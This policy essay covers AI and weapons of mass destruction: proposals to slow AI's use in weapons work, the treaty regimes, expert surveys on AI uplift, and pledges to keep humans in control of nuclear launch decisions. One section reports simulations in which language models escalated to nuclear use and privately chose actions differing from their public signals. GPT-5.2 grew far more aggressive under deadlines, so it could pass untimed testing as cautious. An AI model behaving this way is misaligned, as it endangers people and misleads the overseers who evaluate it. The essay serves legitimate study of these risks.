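# Slowing and Steering the Use of AI in Work on Weapons of Mass Destruction

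## The proposal and the treaties it builds on

Weapons of mass destruction (WMD) are nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and in most definitions radiological ones. Governments restrict them through treaties and export rules written long before today's artificial intelligence (AI) existed. AI is now used in weapons laboratories, chemical plants and military command posts, and researchers disagree about how much it changes the work there. Some people want to slow AI as a whole, while a narrower proposal would delay only its use in weapons work.

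The narrower proposal appears in *The fast and the deadly*, a commentary by Oliver Meier that the European Leadership Network, a think tank on European security, published on 27 June 2024. Meier wrote it for a German Federal Foreign Office conference on AI and WMD held in Berlin the next day.

Meier worries that AI could speed up weapons work and make it accessible to more people. AI can make research and production more efficient, even for an old industrial process like making nuclear material. It can also predict the effects of chemicals that nobody has yet made. In a much-cited experiment, a model generated thousands of probably toxic molecules within hours. People who lack the knowledge to start a weapons project could get advice from a chatbot. AI companies have set their models to refuse such questions, but Meier expects those safeguards to fail sometimes and thinks the spread of the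 models themselves may become the bigger problem.

The last worry is that AI lowers the threshold for using these weapons. According to Meier, all the nuclear-weapon states have begun to build AI into nuclear command and control, meaning the people, sensors, computers and communications they use to warn of attack and to order or prevent nuclear use. Faster analysis of sensor data may give better warning, but it may also help a government plan a strike that disarms its enemy. Since no government can see what AI its rivals have installed, each has reason to fear the worst and hurry its own decisions.

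Meier argues that governments should delay the use of AI throughout work on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, from early research to production and military planning, and keep military AI built for conventional war from spreading to these weapons. Trying to slow AI's development itself would be "a fool's errand", in Meier's view. Governments should also look harder for uses of AI that help control WMD, such as spotting unusual patterns in inspectors' data. The measures have to fit the law and practices of each weapons regime, because the three kinds of weapon come under quite different rules.

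Meier suggests that nuclear-weapon states review whether they would keep control of their weapons at all times with AI in the system, and that they pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's command networks. All states could also be open about AI experiments in biodefence, which outsiders easily mistake for offensive work. Meier's top priority is an understanding between China and the United States on military misuse of AI. According to the commentary, regulation was made easier by the dominance of a few large companies in the AI market in 2024, but export controls do little to contain AI because it is intangible and travels easily. The advantage of a concentrated market has since shrunk with the spread of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

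In the commentary, Meier does not estimate how many months or years of delay any of these measures would cause, or say how anyone would know that the slowing had worked. These omissions are forgivable in a short conference paper, but a proposal to slow something down depends on estimates of the delay, and they have to come from elsewhere.

### Slowing, steering and sequencing

Meier uses "deceleration" and "channelling" without defining them. Deceleration means delaying the use of AI in a given kind of weapons work without trying to slow AI as a whole, as when a company stops its model from answering questions about nerve agents. Channelling means steering AI away from weapons work and towards permitted or protective uses, such as verification and defence, as when an inspectorate uses a similar model to prepare for a site visit. Both usually depend on selective restriction, which means limiting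 particular uses, users, data or capabilities of a technology while leaving the rest open. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) gives several examples of protective uses, including software that helps analysts notice changes at sensitive sites in satellite images, and digital replicas of facilities that help inspectors plan their questions before they arrive.

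The proposal's combination of slowing and steering has a precedent. In the early 2000s, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them, an approach that became known as differential technology development. The order in which technologies arrive can matter more than how fast they arrive. A country that has good vaccines and clean indoor air before anyone can cheaply design a pathogen is much better off than one that gets them afterwards. A later working paper, *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into a principle for governments. Its model case is low-emission energy, which public support brought forward as a substitute for a more harmful technology.

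*Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al, 2024), the peer-reviewed successor to that paper, renamed the idea and stated two conditions for it to work. Somebody has to be able to foresee, or at least recognise, what a technology will do, and somebody has to be able to change when it arrives relative to other technologies. Sandbrink et al conclude that both are sometimes possible, which is probably right.

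Meier's proposal is harder to carry out than differential development, which compares separate technologies, such as a vaccine platform and a pathogen-design tool, and funds one before the other. With a general-purpose AI model, the protective and the dangerous technology may be the same file, in which case nobody can bring forward its ability to read satellite images and postpone its ability to suggest reaction routes. The remaining option is to separate the uses by controlling who gets access, which data the model learns from, or which questions it will answer. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) makes a recommendation of this sort, to delay and restrict broad access to AI capabilities that favour attackers and to strengthen defenders' use of AI.

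There are reasons to doubt that states will manage deceleration. Shaw and his co-authors draw on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who argue that restraint is harder when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and when it is deeply integrated into both the armed forces and the economy. AI has both features. *Controlling Tomorrow* (2019) notes that arms control mostly covers weapons that at least one side already has, and traces this partly to secrecy. States keep new technology secret to stop it from spreading, but this also hides how far everyone has got, so rivals have often caught up before anyone proposes a limit. Deceleration requires governments to act during this early period, when they know least about each other's progress.

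### The rules already in place

Meier's answer to such doubts is that nobody has to start from nothing. Five sets of rules already restrict WMD.

| Rules | In force since | Who is bound | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | 1970 | Most states, but not India, Israel or Pakistan; North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 | Inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
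| Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) | 1975 | Most states | No inspectorate; a party may complain to the UN Security Council |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) | 1997 | Every UN member except Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan | Inspectors of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) |
| Security Council resolution 1540 | 2004 | All UN members | A Council committee that reviews national reports |
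| Supplier groups for export control | 1970s onwards | Member governments, by political commitment only | Each government's own licensing office |

The NPT sets different rules for nuclear-weapon states and other members. It defines nuclear-weapon states as countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the text on the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs website, bars these five from giving nuclear weapons to anyone or helping a non-nuclear state "in any way" to make them. The other members agree not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, or seek help making them. All members, including the five, undertake to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline. So a nuclear-weapon state would break the treaty by giving a non-nuclear one an AI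 model built for warhead design, but nothing in the text would prohibit it from using the model on its own warheads.

Non-nuclear parties must accept IAEA safeguards on all the uranium, plutonium and other such material in their peaceful activities, so that inspectors can detect any diversion to weapons. These safeguards don't cover designs on a computer, but that gap is limited because no design works without the material. Material is therefore a good control point, meaning a step that weapons work must pass through and that someone can watch or block. The treaty is weaker politically. Any party may leave on three months' notice, and the 2026 review conference ended without an agreed final document. Shaw and colleagues report that negotiators had by then removed every mention of AI from the draft.

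The chemical convention applies the same ban to all its parties. They may never develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, or help others to do so, and they must destroy any they have. Chemical weapons were hard to define because most toxic chemicals are dual use, meaning they can serve both peaceful and hostile purposes. The drafters settled on a definition based on purpose, known as the general purpose criterion. Under Article II, a toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a purpose the treaty allows and keeps it in a type and quantity that fits that purpose. The allowed purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement.

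Industry, for example, lawfully uses huge amounts of chlorine. But The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?*, written after the April 2018 attack on Douma in Syria, explains that chlorine becomes a chemical weapon when someone releases it to harm people. The drafters also wanted to cover chemicals that did not exist yet, so the definition applies regardless of where a chemical comes from or how it is made. The ban therefore needs no amendment to cover a new compound devised by an AI model.

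The convention's verification is narrower than its ban. Its tightest declaration and inspection rules apply to chemicals named in three lists, called schedules. Under the definition in OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, a chemical meant for weapons counts as one whether or not it is listed. But a newly designed compound will be on none of the lists, and an inspector on a routine visit has no particular reason to look for it. The OPCW can also inspect a suspected site when a party requests a challenge inspection, and it can investigate alleged use. It sends samples to outside laboratories, which must pass regular proficiency tests to keep their status, according to the *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a student briefing from the World Federation of United Nations Associations (WFUNA).

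The biological convention also contains a general purpose criterion. Parties may never develop, make, store or obtain a biological agent or toxin unless a peaceful purpose, such as making vaccines, justifies both the type and the amount. The ban applies wherever the agent or toxin comes from and however someone made it. The criterion therefore covers AI-designed pathogens, just as its chemical counterpart covers AI-designed nerve agents, but the convention has no inspectorate to check compliance. Shaw, Herzog and Potter expect that absence to matter more as AI enters the practical work of synthetic biology, because a dangerous capability could emerge before anyone can confidently say that a weapons programme exists.

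All three treaties bind governments, not terrorist groups, and before 2004 many countries had no law against a private citizen making a biological weapon. The Security Council addressed part of this problem that year with resolution 1540, which it adopted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, making it binding on every member. The resolution requires states to refrain from supporting non-state actors who seek nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, to make such attempts a crime, to secure sensitive materials and to control exports. It covers "related" technology as well as goods, but only technology that a treaty, a supplier arrangement or a national list already includes. Some states have written thorough laws and others have done very little, and the committee that reads their reports has no power to carry out inspections.

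The supplier groups are the least formal of the five. Governments formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India's 1974 nuclear test, and the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological goods, after Iraq used chemical weapons in the 1980s. The Missile Technology Control Regime covers means of delivery. Members agree by consensus on lists of equipment, materials, software and technical data, and each then decides on export licences under its own law. The groups can revise a list much faster than states can amend a treaty. But they bind only their members, and the lists work best for physical goods that customs officers can find in a shipment.

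These restrictions were one side of a bargain in which states gave up the weapons and were promised access to the peaceful technology. The NPT affirms an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and a right to take part in the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. The biological convention has a similar clause. The chemical convention goes further. Under *Article XI Economic and Technological Development*, parties may not keep restrictions among themselves that are incompatible with the convention's obligations and that would impede trade or the spread of chemical knowledge for peaceful ends. Many developing countries have long complained that the Australia Group maintains such restrictions. The OPCW calls its job of upholding the ban while promoting exchange a "very delicate balancing-act".

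These clauses constrain deceleration. If a rich country withheld AI chemistry tools from other parties, they would probably cite Article XI in complaint, and the more useful the tools were for medicine and farming, the stronger their case would be. Channelling fits the bargain better because it offers those parties something. Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026) seem to have this problem in mind in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*. Their principles, which followed a meeting of more than 100 experts in California, pair limits on access to dangerous capabilities with efforts to reduce states' incentives to seek them.

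### Where AI enters weapons work

How much this matters depends on what AI contributes to a weapons programme. *Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, September 2025) is the broadest attempt to answer that question. It covers all three kinds of weapon and divides the work into five stages. Research and development yields the knowledge and designs. Acquisition means obtaining source materials, equipment and facilities. Production scales up from small batches, weaponisation turns the product into a usable device, and delivery brings the device to its target.

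A weapons programme has to succeed at every stage, so help with design is of little use to a group that cannot get the material. For the same reason, slowing the use of AI at a stage that was never the bottleneck does not delay the programme.

The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency paid for the study, which took a year and looked five to ten years ahead. Bajema and Zarka first reviewed the literature and conducted interviews, then sent specialists a survey of about 150 questions on the effect of AI at each stage. Respondents answered only in their own fields. Most core questions received 20 to 42 answers on nuclear weapons, 29 to 53 on biological weapons and 17 to 34 on chemical weapons. People from government, universities and industry then reviewed the results at a workshop and sketched plausible near-term scenarios.

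They started from the premise that a machine-learning model can help with a step in weapons work only if somebody has turned that step into data or automated it so that software can run it. Genomes are easily turned into data, but little data exists on how to keep a living agent potent outside the laboratory, because that skill has few civilian uses. Bajema and Zarka add a third route, through machines such as 3D printers and gene synthesizers, which take digital instructions and produce physical things.

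The experts expected AI to make work on nuclear weapons more efficient but to change little about who can build them. AI can help with simulation, component design and maintaining existing stockpiles, but it cannot supply weapons-usable uranium or plutonium, and the most valuable design data are secret.

The biological findings are more uneven. AI helps most at the start, with searching the literature and designing proteins. Respondents also saw major gains from automation in production, chiefly for well-funded programmes. Many described biology as "messy", and respondents thought the later work of stabilising and dispersing living organisms was still hard.

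There was a strong consensus among respondents that AI can help predict toxicity and design new chemical weapons agents, given enough data, and many noted that such tools already exist. But the old agents work, so a weapons programme has little reason to invent new ones. Buying precursors in bulk and handling them safely are also as difficult as before.

All three sets of findings involve tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey, such as a technician's sense that a culture is about to fail. Bajema and Zarka accept that AI can write down some of what experts know and suggest fixes when an experiment goes wrong, but they do not think it can replace an expert's manual skill or judgement. They also note that new automated equipment may itself require tacit skills.

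The title therefore describes the change so far as evolution rather than revolution. Respondents thought AI speeds up the work of people who already have skill and money, but doubted that it makes novices their equals. They expected the greatest near-term effect in planning, operational support and disinformation, such as false reports of an outbreak that confuse the public health response. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to slow such uses through the existing treaties. A state that planned a chemical attack with AI would breach the convention, but IAEA and OPCW inspectors count material and visit plants, which would not reveal the planning or the disinformation.

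Bajema and Zarka also stress the importance of intent. Few terrorist groups have tried to act on an interest in these weapons, even as information became easier to find over three decades, and groups that want to kill people usually have simpler means. This is a fair point, but it is less reassuring for weapons that could kill on a very large scale, because a single exception could cause that much harm.

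The study is less clear about who gains most. In the main text, it is states with strong technical expertise and their own data. In the appendix, advanced nuclear states gain little because they have already optimised their designs, and for biological and chemical weapons the greatest advantage goes to "mid-level actors", such as scientists who know the biology but have never made a weapon. The difference matters for policy because a refusal built into a public chatbot may hinder a mid-level scientist but does not affect a state that trains its own model.

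These findings are all informed opinion. Bajema and Zarka say they chose specialists who advise or support governments because there are few historical cases to study. Most respondents came from the United States and allied countries. Few people answered each question, and the published results use words like "most" and "a majority" instead of percentages, so a reader cannot tell a narrow split from near unanimity. Nobody in the study built anything or watched a novice try. That kind of evidence comes from trials of uplift, which is how much more successful a person is at a harmful task when using AI than when using other available tools.

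The study has also aged quickly. Its doubts about novices rest partly on the fact that public models in 2024 and 2025 tended to invent plausible falsehoods that a beginner could not catch. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports, citing an industry safety review, that by June 2026 several leading AI companies had added restrictions because they could not rule out that their models would help novices develop chemical or biological weapons. That is far from showing that the models would help, but the companies were also far less sure than many of the experts Bajema and Zarka interviewed, who thought that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably could not use the answers. Bajema and Zarka expected this to change if AI came to work through capable robots, or if general models matched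 human knowledge in every field. Their findings on nuclear material depend much less on the quality of the software, and are about as well supported as they were in 2025.

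## Pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions

Inspectors can watch for uranium and plutonium, but outsiders may never learn that a government has added AI to the command of nuclear weapons it already has, because the change requires little more than software and data. The main restriction governments have offered is a promise that a human will always make the final decision on whether to launch.

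### AI's part before the decision

Command and control begins long before a launch order. Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, list its functions as situational awareness, planning, decision-making, force management and the execution of orders. Militaries can use AI for most of these without giving it any authority to launch. A model in an early-warning centre can sort signals from satellites and radars and estimate whether they show a missile. Intelligence analysts can use one to search images for mobile launchers that have left their garages. Planning software can match weapons to targets and list options for commanders, and communications software can route messages around damaged links.

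The United States already uses AI for some of this work. The commander of US nuclear forces told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission, according to *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026). Kimball heads the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group.

How much control a person has over a nuclear launch decision depends on what happens in the minutes before it. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. Suppose satellites detect a launch in minute 2, radars begin to track the missiles in minute 12, and officers reach the president in minute 15. If the president wants to fire the country's own land-based missiles before the attack destroys them, the order has to go out by about minute 23, because the crews need time to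 confirm it and act. The president therefore has about eight minutes to decide. In this scenario, by the time officers reach the president, software has already merged the sensor data into one picture, estimated a 97 percent probability that the attack is real, drafted three responses and recommended one.

The president can accept the recommendation, pick another response or wait. But eight minutes is too short to look at the raw signals, find out how the software has handled false alarms, or ask why it left out a fourth response. The advisers on the call may know only what is on the same screen. A person makes the decision, but the software has supplied both the account of the situation and the list of options.

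People under stress also tend to trust a computer's advice over their own judgement, which psychologists call automation bias. Mennesson and Harjani add that developers have very little data to train or test such a system with. It may do well in simulations and then fail in real use, and an adversary who tampered with the training data could teach it to ignore certain threats.

A false alarm in 1983 suggests that merging warning data into a single picture could make errors harder to catch. On the night of 26 September, Soviet satellites reported five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, called it a false alarm because he thought a real first strike would involve far more missiles, he knew the satellite system was new, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for the heat of launches. Petrov could compare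 two sources and doubt one of them, but an officer whose software merges the sources first sees only the combined result and needs some other reason to distrust it. Good software might also have recognised the sunlight and dismissed the alarm faster than Petrov did, which is the best argument for using AI in early warning.

### Language models in simulated crises

Leaders might one day ask a language model for advice in such a crisis, and researchers have begun to test what advice the models would give. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 simulated crises at King's College London in which language models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair met six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself.

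Each turn had three phases. A model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next move, and then publicly signaled its intentions and privately chose an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 actions, described in words, that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program simulated an accident by replacing a model's action with a more violent one, and it informed only the side whose action had been replaced.

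In 95 percent of the games at least one side reached the level that Payne labels tactical nuclear use, and 76 percent reached the level of threatening strategic strikes. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower step, and the accident rule raised that to all-out war. No model picked any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. Nuclear moves rarely worked as threats, since opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of them.

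The 95 percent figure may overstate actual use. Payne appears to count every move at or above a certain point on the ladder, and the threat of a strategic strike sits above that point although it involves no explosion. In one game, Claude described such a threat in its reasoning as staying below actual nuclear use.

The important finding for launch pledges is that GPT-5.2 behaved differently under deadlines. It crossed the tactical threshold in 17 percent of its games without a time limit and in all of its games with one. Against other models, it lost all four of its open-ended games but won six of eight with a deadline. A government that had tested the model only in exercises without deadlines might have mistaken it for a cautious adviser.

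These numbers are small, and Payne notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios could account for part of the change. The states and victory conditions were also artificial, and because no people played the same games, the results cannot show whether people would have done better. Lamparth and colleagues (2024), whom Payne cites, did compare models with national security experts in a US-China crisis, and found the models significantly more aggressive. Newer models have since replaced all three of Payne's, and Payne accepts that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. The simulations are weak evidence of what any real command system would recommend, but better evidence that a model's advice can change with the framing of the question, which in a real crisis would include a deadline.

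### What governments have promised

Nuclear-armed states have made the promise several times, in words that differ a good deal.

| Date | Who | What humans are to control |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | United States, Britain and France | All actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use |
| November 2024 | United States and China (Biden and Xi) | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
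| May 2026 | Russia | Nuclear weapons in general, with human judgement in a "decisive role" |
| 2026 | United States | Informing and carrying out the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use |
| November 2026 | United States and China (Trump and Xi) | Major military operations, according to a US official |

The 2022 promise is the most demanding of these because it includes "informing" a decision. Taken literally, it would also require a government to keep people in charge of the warning data and the options on the president's screen. Kimball points out that the State Department used nearly the same words in a 2023 draft of its political declaration on military AI, but that the published version lacks them.

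When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru in November 2024, they affirmed human control only over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A president who approved the software's first recommendation in the eight-minute example above would fully satisfy that statement. The agreement was still notable because China had long resisted talks on nuclear arms. Asia Financial reported in *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* that an official Chinese summary used similar wording to the American one, but it was unclear whether further talks would follow.

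Russia and the United States made their 2026 statements in their national reports to the NPT review conference. In its report, the United States returned to the wording "informing and executing". All five nuclear-weapon states have therefore endorsed human control in some form, but their endorsements do not all cover the same things.

### Resolution 80/23 and the case against it

In 2025 Mexico asked the UN General Assembly to turn these separate statements into a common demand. The Assembly adopted the result on 1 December as resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*. It has four operative paragraphs and is not legally binding.

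In the first paragraph, the Assembly demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, for as long as nuclear weapons exist. In the second, it urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that affirm this, explain how they put it into practice, and declare that such systems will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves. It also invites them to report on their measures voluntarily, as far as national security allows. In the third, it calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures in existing disarmament forums. In the fourth, it places the subject on the provisional agenda of its next session, which opened in September 2026.

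The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea as opponents, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The other three nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, abstained.

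The United States, Britain and France voted against a demand that resembled their own 2022 promise. According to RSIS, they explained that the text did not reflect the benefits AI could bring to command systems, and China gave similar reasons for abstaining. Russia thought it was too early for the Assembly to take up the subject because the nuclear-weapon states had not yet discussed it among themselves. Pakistan objected that AI also creates nuclear risks outside command systems, and that nuclear-armed states differ in how they run these systems and how much they disclose. RSIS reports no explanation from India, Israel or North Korea.

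The complaint about benefits has some basis. The preamble mentions opportunities for AI in disarmament and its verification, but not in better warning of an attack. Switzerland voted for the resolution but thought it should have said more about how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. However, the operative paragraphs do not forbid early-warning systems that use AI. The Assembly assumed that some command systems will contain AI and asked that people stay in charge of them.

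The breadth of the demand is harder to defend, because it covers whole command, control and communications systems, whereas Biden and Xi spoke only of the decision to launch nuclear weapons. A cautious government lawyer could read it as requiring a person to supervise every automatic rerouting of a message. Switzerland also found that the text did not account for what is specific to human control over nuclear weapons, or describe the follow-up work concretely enough.

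Russia's objection would be stronger if the nuclear-weapon states were discussing the matter. Kimball says they have had no sustained talks on how each plans to put human control into practice, so waiting for them could take indefinitely long. Egypt, which voted in favour, complained in the committee that Mexico had given up much of the draft's ambition to seek agreement and that the nuclear-weapon states "still elected to turn their back".

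Mennesson and Harjani think those states wanted to stop even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their conduct. The other votes that day fit this reading. A general resolution on military AI received 167 votes and one on autonomous weapons received 164, each nearly fifty more than the nuclear text. Britain and France neither opposed these resolutions nor abstained. The United States opposed both, and its delegation warned that the general resolution could lead to a "global governance regime" for AI, according to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025). American opposition therefore seems to be partly about the UN having any say over AI, while British and French opposition seems to be more about nuclear weapons.

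### Diplomacy in 2026

The NPT review conference gave the five nuclear-weapon states a chance to repeat their promises together. The first draft of its final document referred to maintaining human control over nuclear weapons and to the risks of entangling conventional and strategic forces. Both references were gone by the fourth revision, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). That revision put more weight on discussions of the "risks and benefits" of emerging technologies, a phrase consistent with the Western objection to resolution 80/23.

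The conference failed because of a dispute over Iran, not AI. But a general sentence on human control had already been dropped from the text, even though each of the five had endorsed the idea elsewhere.

The United States and China went further on their own in September, when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in Washington to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI. The two governments also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. None of these measures slows the development or use of AI, and Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

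The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Public information about their understanding on military AI comes from officials' accounts, not an agreed text. The fullest account is from Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, who told CNBC the next day that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. He then made a narrower claim, that neither side would launch a "major military operation" without involving a human. Both statements appear in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

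The Chinese account is more general. Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or be monitored, and that they have not yet settled which operations count as major.

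A nuclear launch would presumably count as a major operation, but Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons. Being "involved" is also a weaker requirement than being in control. On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration repeating that nobody can win a nuclear war and promising a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* reports no timetable for that dialogue and no pledge about AI in the declaration. The declaration would have been an obvious place to pledge to keep humans in control of launch decisions, since all three governments had already done so separately.

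Governments without nuclear weapons have continued to press for human control. At a conference on 4 December, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons, called on the nine nuclear-armed states to ensure it. None of the nine attended, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure human control* (2026).

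Talks on other military AI have not moved faster. The third in a series of summits on responsible military AI took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Kimball says the series has done important work but lacks American, Russian and Chinese support and covers too many subjects to deal properly with nuclear command. Diplomats have also discussed autonomous weapons for years, but the review conference in Geneva in November ended without settling whether binding negotiations would begin, as EconoTimes reported in *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026). The nuclear pledges are not a poor result by comparison, since the states with the weapons have at least made a commitment.

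### Checking a promise about software

Other governments have no good way to check whether a state is keeping such a pledge. Kimball argues that states could verify a freeze on launchers from a distance because satellites can count missile silos, but satellites cannot show whether a person or a program selects the options in a command centre. An inspector would need access to the software, procedures and staff, which are among a state's most closely held secrets because a rival who understood them could attack them. Even full access would show only how the system worked that day, and the next update could change it.

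A rival might be able to observe an exercise and see officers giving orders, but it could not tell from this whether they had real control, because officers would also give orders if they were only confirming what the software recommended. To find out, it would need to know how often the officers disagree with the software, what other information they have, and what happens to those who overrule it.

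The vague wording makes this worse. According to RSIS, governments have yet to settle what human control and oversight mean. The US phrase "in the loop" could mean that an officer examines the evidence independently or just presses a button when a light turns green. A government could move from the first arrangement to the second and still truthfully say it had kept its promise.

Governments also have a motive to reduce human control over launch decisions. Deterrence depends on the enemy's belief that retaliation will come, and a threat that does not depend on a frightened leader may be easier to believe. Payne cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) which suggest that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because they reduce human control. A government that feared a strike on its leadership could find such systems attractive.

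It is hard to say how much the pledges delay the use of AI. None of the five nuclear-weapon states says that it wants software to order a launch, so the promise may only describe what they would have done anyway. It still has some use, because a government that later wanted to automate the decision would have to break its word or act in secret, and its own officers could cite the promise in objecting. There is no sign that the pledges have delayed the use of AI for warning, analysis or planning. The American commander's testimony came more than three years after the United States joined the promise on "informing" decisions.

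AI used by conventional forces could also end up influencing nuclear decisions despite the pledge. Meier's hope of keeping this AI away from nuclear weapons depends on a clear line between conventional and nuclear systems, but according to Kimball, the Pentagon plans to integrate its command systems for the two. In 2024 the commander of US nuclear forces spoke of AI's potential for "more effective integration" of conventional and nuclear capabilities. Once the systems share sensors, networks and software, a model that the armed forces bought to find tanks can contribute to a nuclear warning without anyone separately deciding to use it for that.

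Systems shared by conventional and nuclear forces are also dangerous in a crisis. An attacker might break into a network to disrupt conventional operations, and the defender, who uses the same network for nuclear weapons, might think the attacker is trying to disable its nuclear deterrent. A software error in a conventional system could also spread to a nuclear one.

The fear of a disarming strike, which Meier raised, can grow without any AI in nuclear command. Kimball describes AI that continuously tracks another country's submarines and mobile missiles, together with autonomous weapons that wait near them, and warns that the other country might build more weapons or fire first in a crisis. Pledges about who decides on a launch do not address this fear. The fear also leaves humans less time to decide, which weakens the pledges even where governments keep them.

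### Failsafe reviews

A failsafe review is useful and does not require governments to trust each other. Each government searches its own nuclear forces, warning sensors and communications for ways in which an error, a hacker or a disobedient officer could cause a launch, and fixes what it finds. Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former US ambassador to the UN, led such a review for the Pentagon in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered a new one in 2021. Meier's suggestion that nuclear-weapon states check whether they would always keep control with AI in the system amounts to such a review.

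Reviewers who took the eight-minute example seriously would ask whether the president's advisers can see the separate sensor readings behind the software's estimate, and whether anyone on the call has a source that the software does not use. They would test the software with false alarms and tampered data, and Payne's results suggest running each test both with and without a deadline. They would also trace where every component came from, since software from a conventional programme may not have had a nuclear safety check.

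Kimball proposes "firebreaks" that such a review could recommend. One is to keep early-warning AI physically disconnected from launch systems, so that no software error can pass between them. Another is to bar AI from choosing nuclear targets, including when new targets must be chosen quickly after a nuclear war has begun. These rules are much clearer than a promise of human control, because an engineer inside the system can check whether a cable connects the two systems or a planning program is in use. Kimball also wants nuclear-armed states to regularly tell a standing group of government experts what AI they use and what precautions they take.

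Secrecy limits how much a review can reassure other countries. Russian officials cannot know whether an American review was thorough, and the United States would not publish the weaknesses it found. Each side would still be safer if the other had fewer false alarms, even if it could not confirm the repairs. But a review can leave the government that conducts it with less time to decide. Slower software, separate sensors and an extra person to consult all use up part of the eight minutes, and a government that plans to launch before enemy missiles land will be reluctant to give up any of that time. Kimball therefore also wants nuclear-armed states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation, which would give the person in charge more time to question a computer's warning.

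## Nuclear weapons knowledge: secrecy, filters and the weapons laboratories

Launch pledges apply to weapons that governments already have. To stop others from learning how to build them, the United States relies on a secrecy law that has no close equivalent in biology. At least one AI company has built a filter for the same purpose, with help from the officials who keep those secrets.

### Secret from the moment of creation

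Most American secrets become secret when an official decides to classify them, but nuclear weapons information is secret by default. The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, restricts all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, on the production of the nuclear material for them, and on the use of that material to generate energy, except for what the government has declassified. The Act calls this information Restricted Data. Lawyers call it "born secret", because a new idea about warhead design is secret as soon as someone has it, even if that person works outside government and has never seen a classified document.

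It is unclear how far this rule binds private citizens. In 1979 the government obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that a journalist had pieced together without access to classified documents. It dropped the case when a newspaper printed similar material, so no appeals court ruled on the question. The same doubt now applies to AI. A literal reading of the Act would make a model's answer Restricted Data if the model derived a secret from public physics, even if neither the user nor the company realised it.

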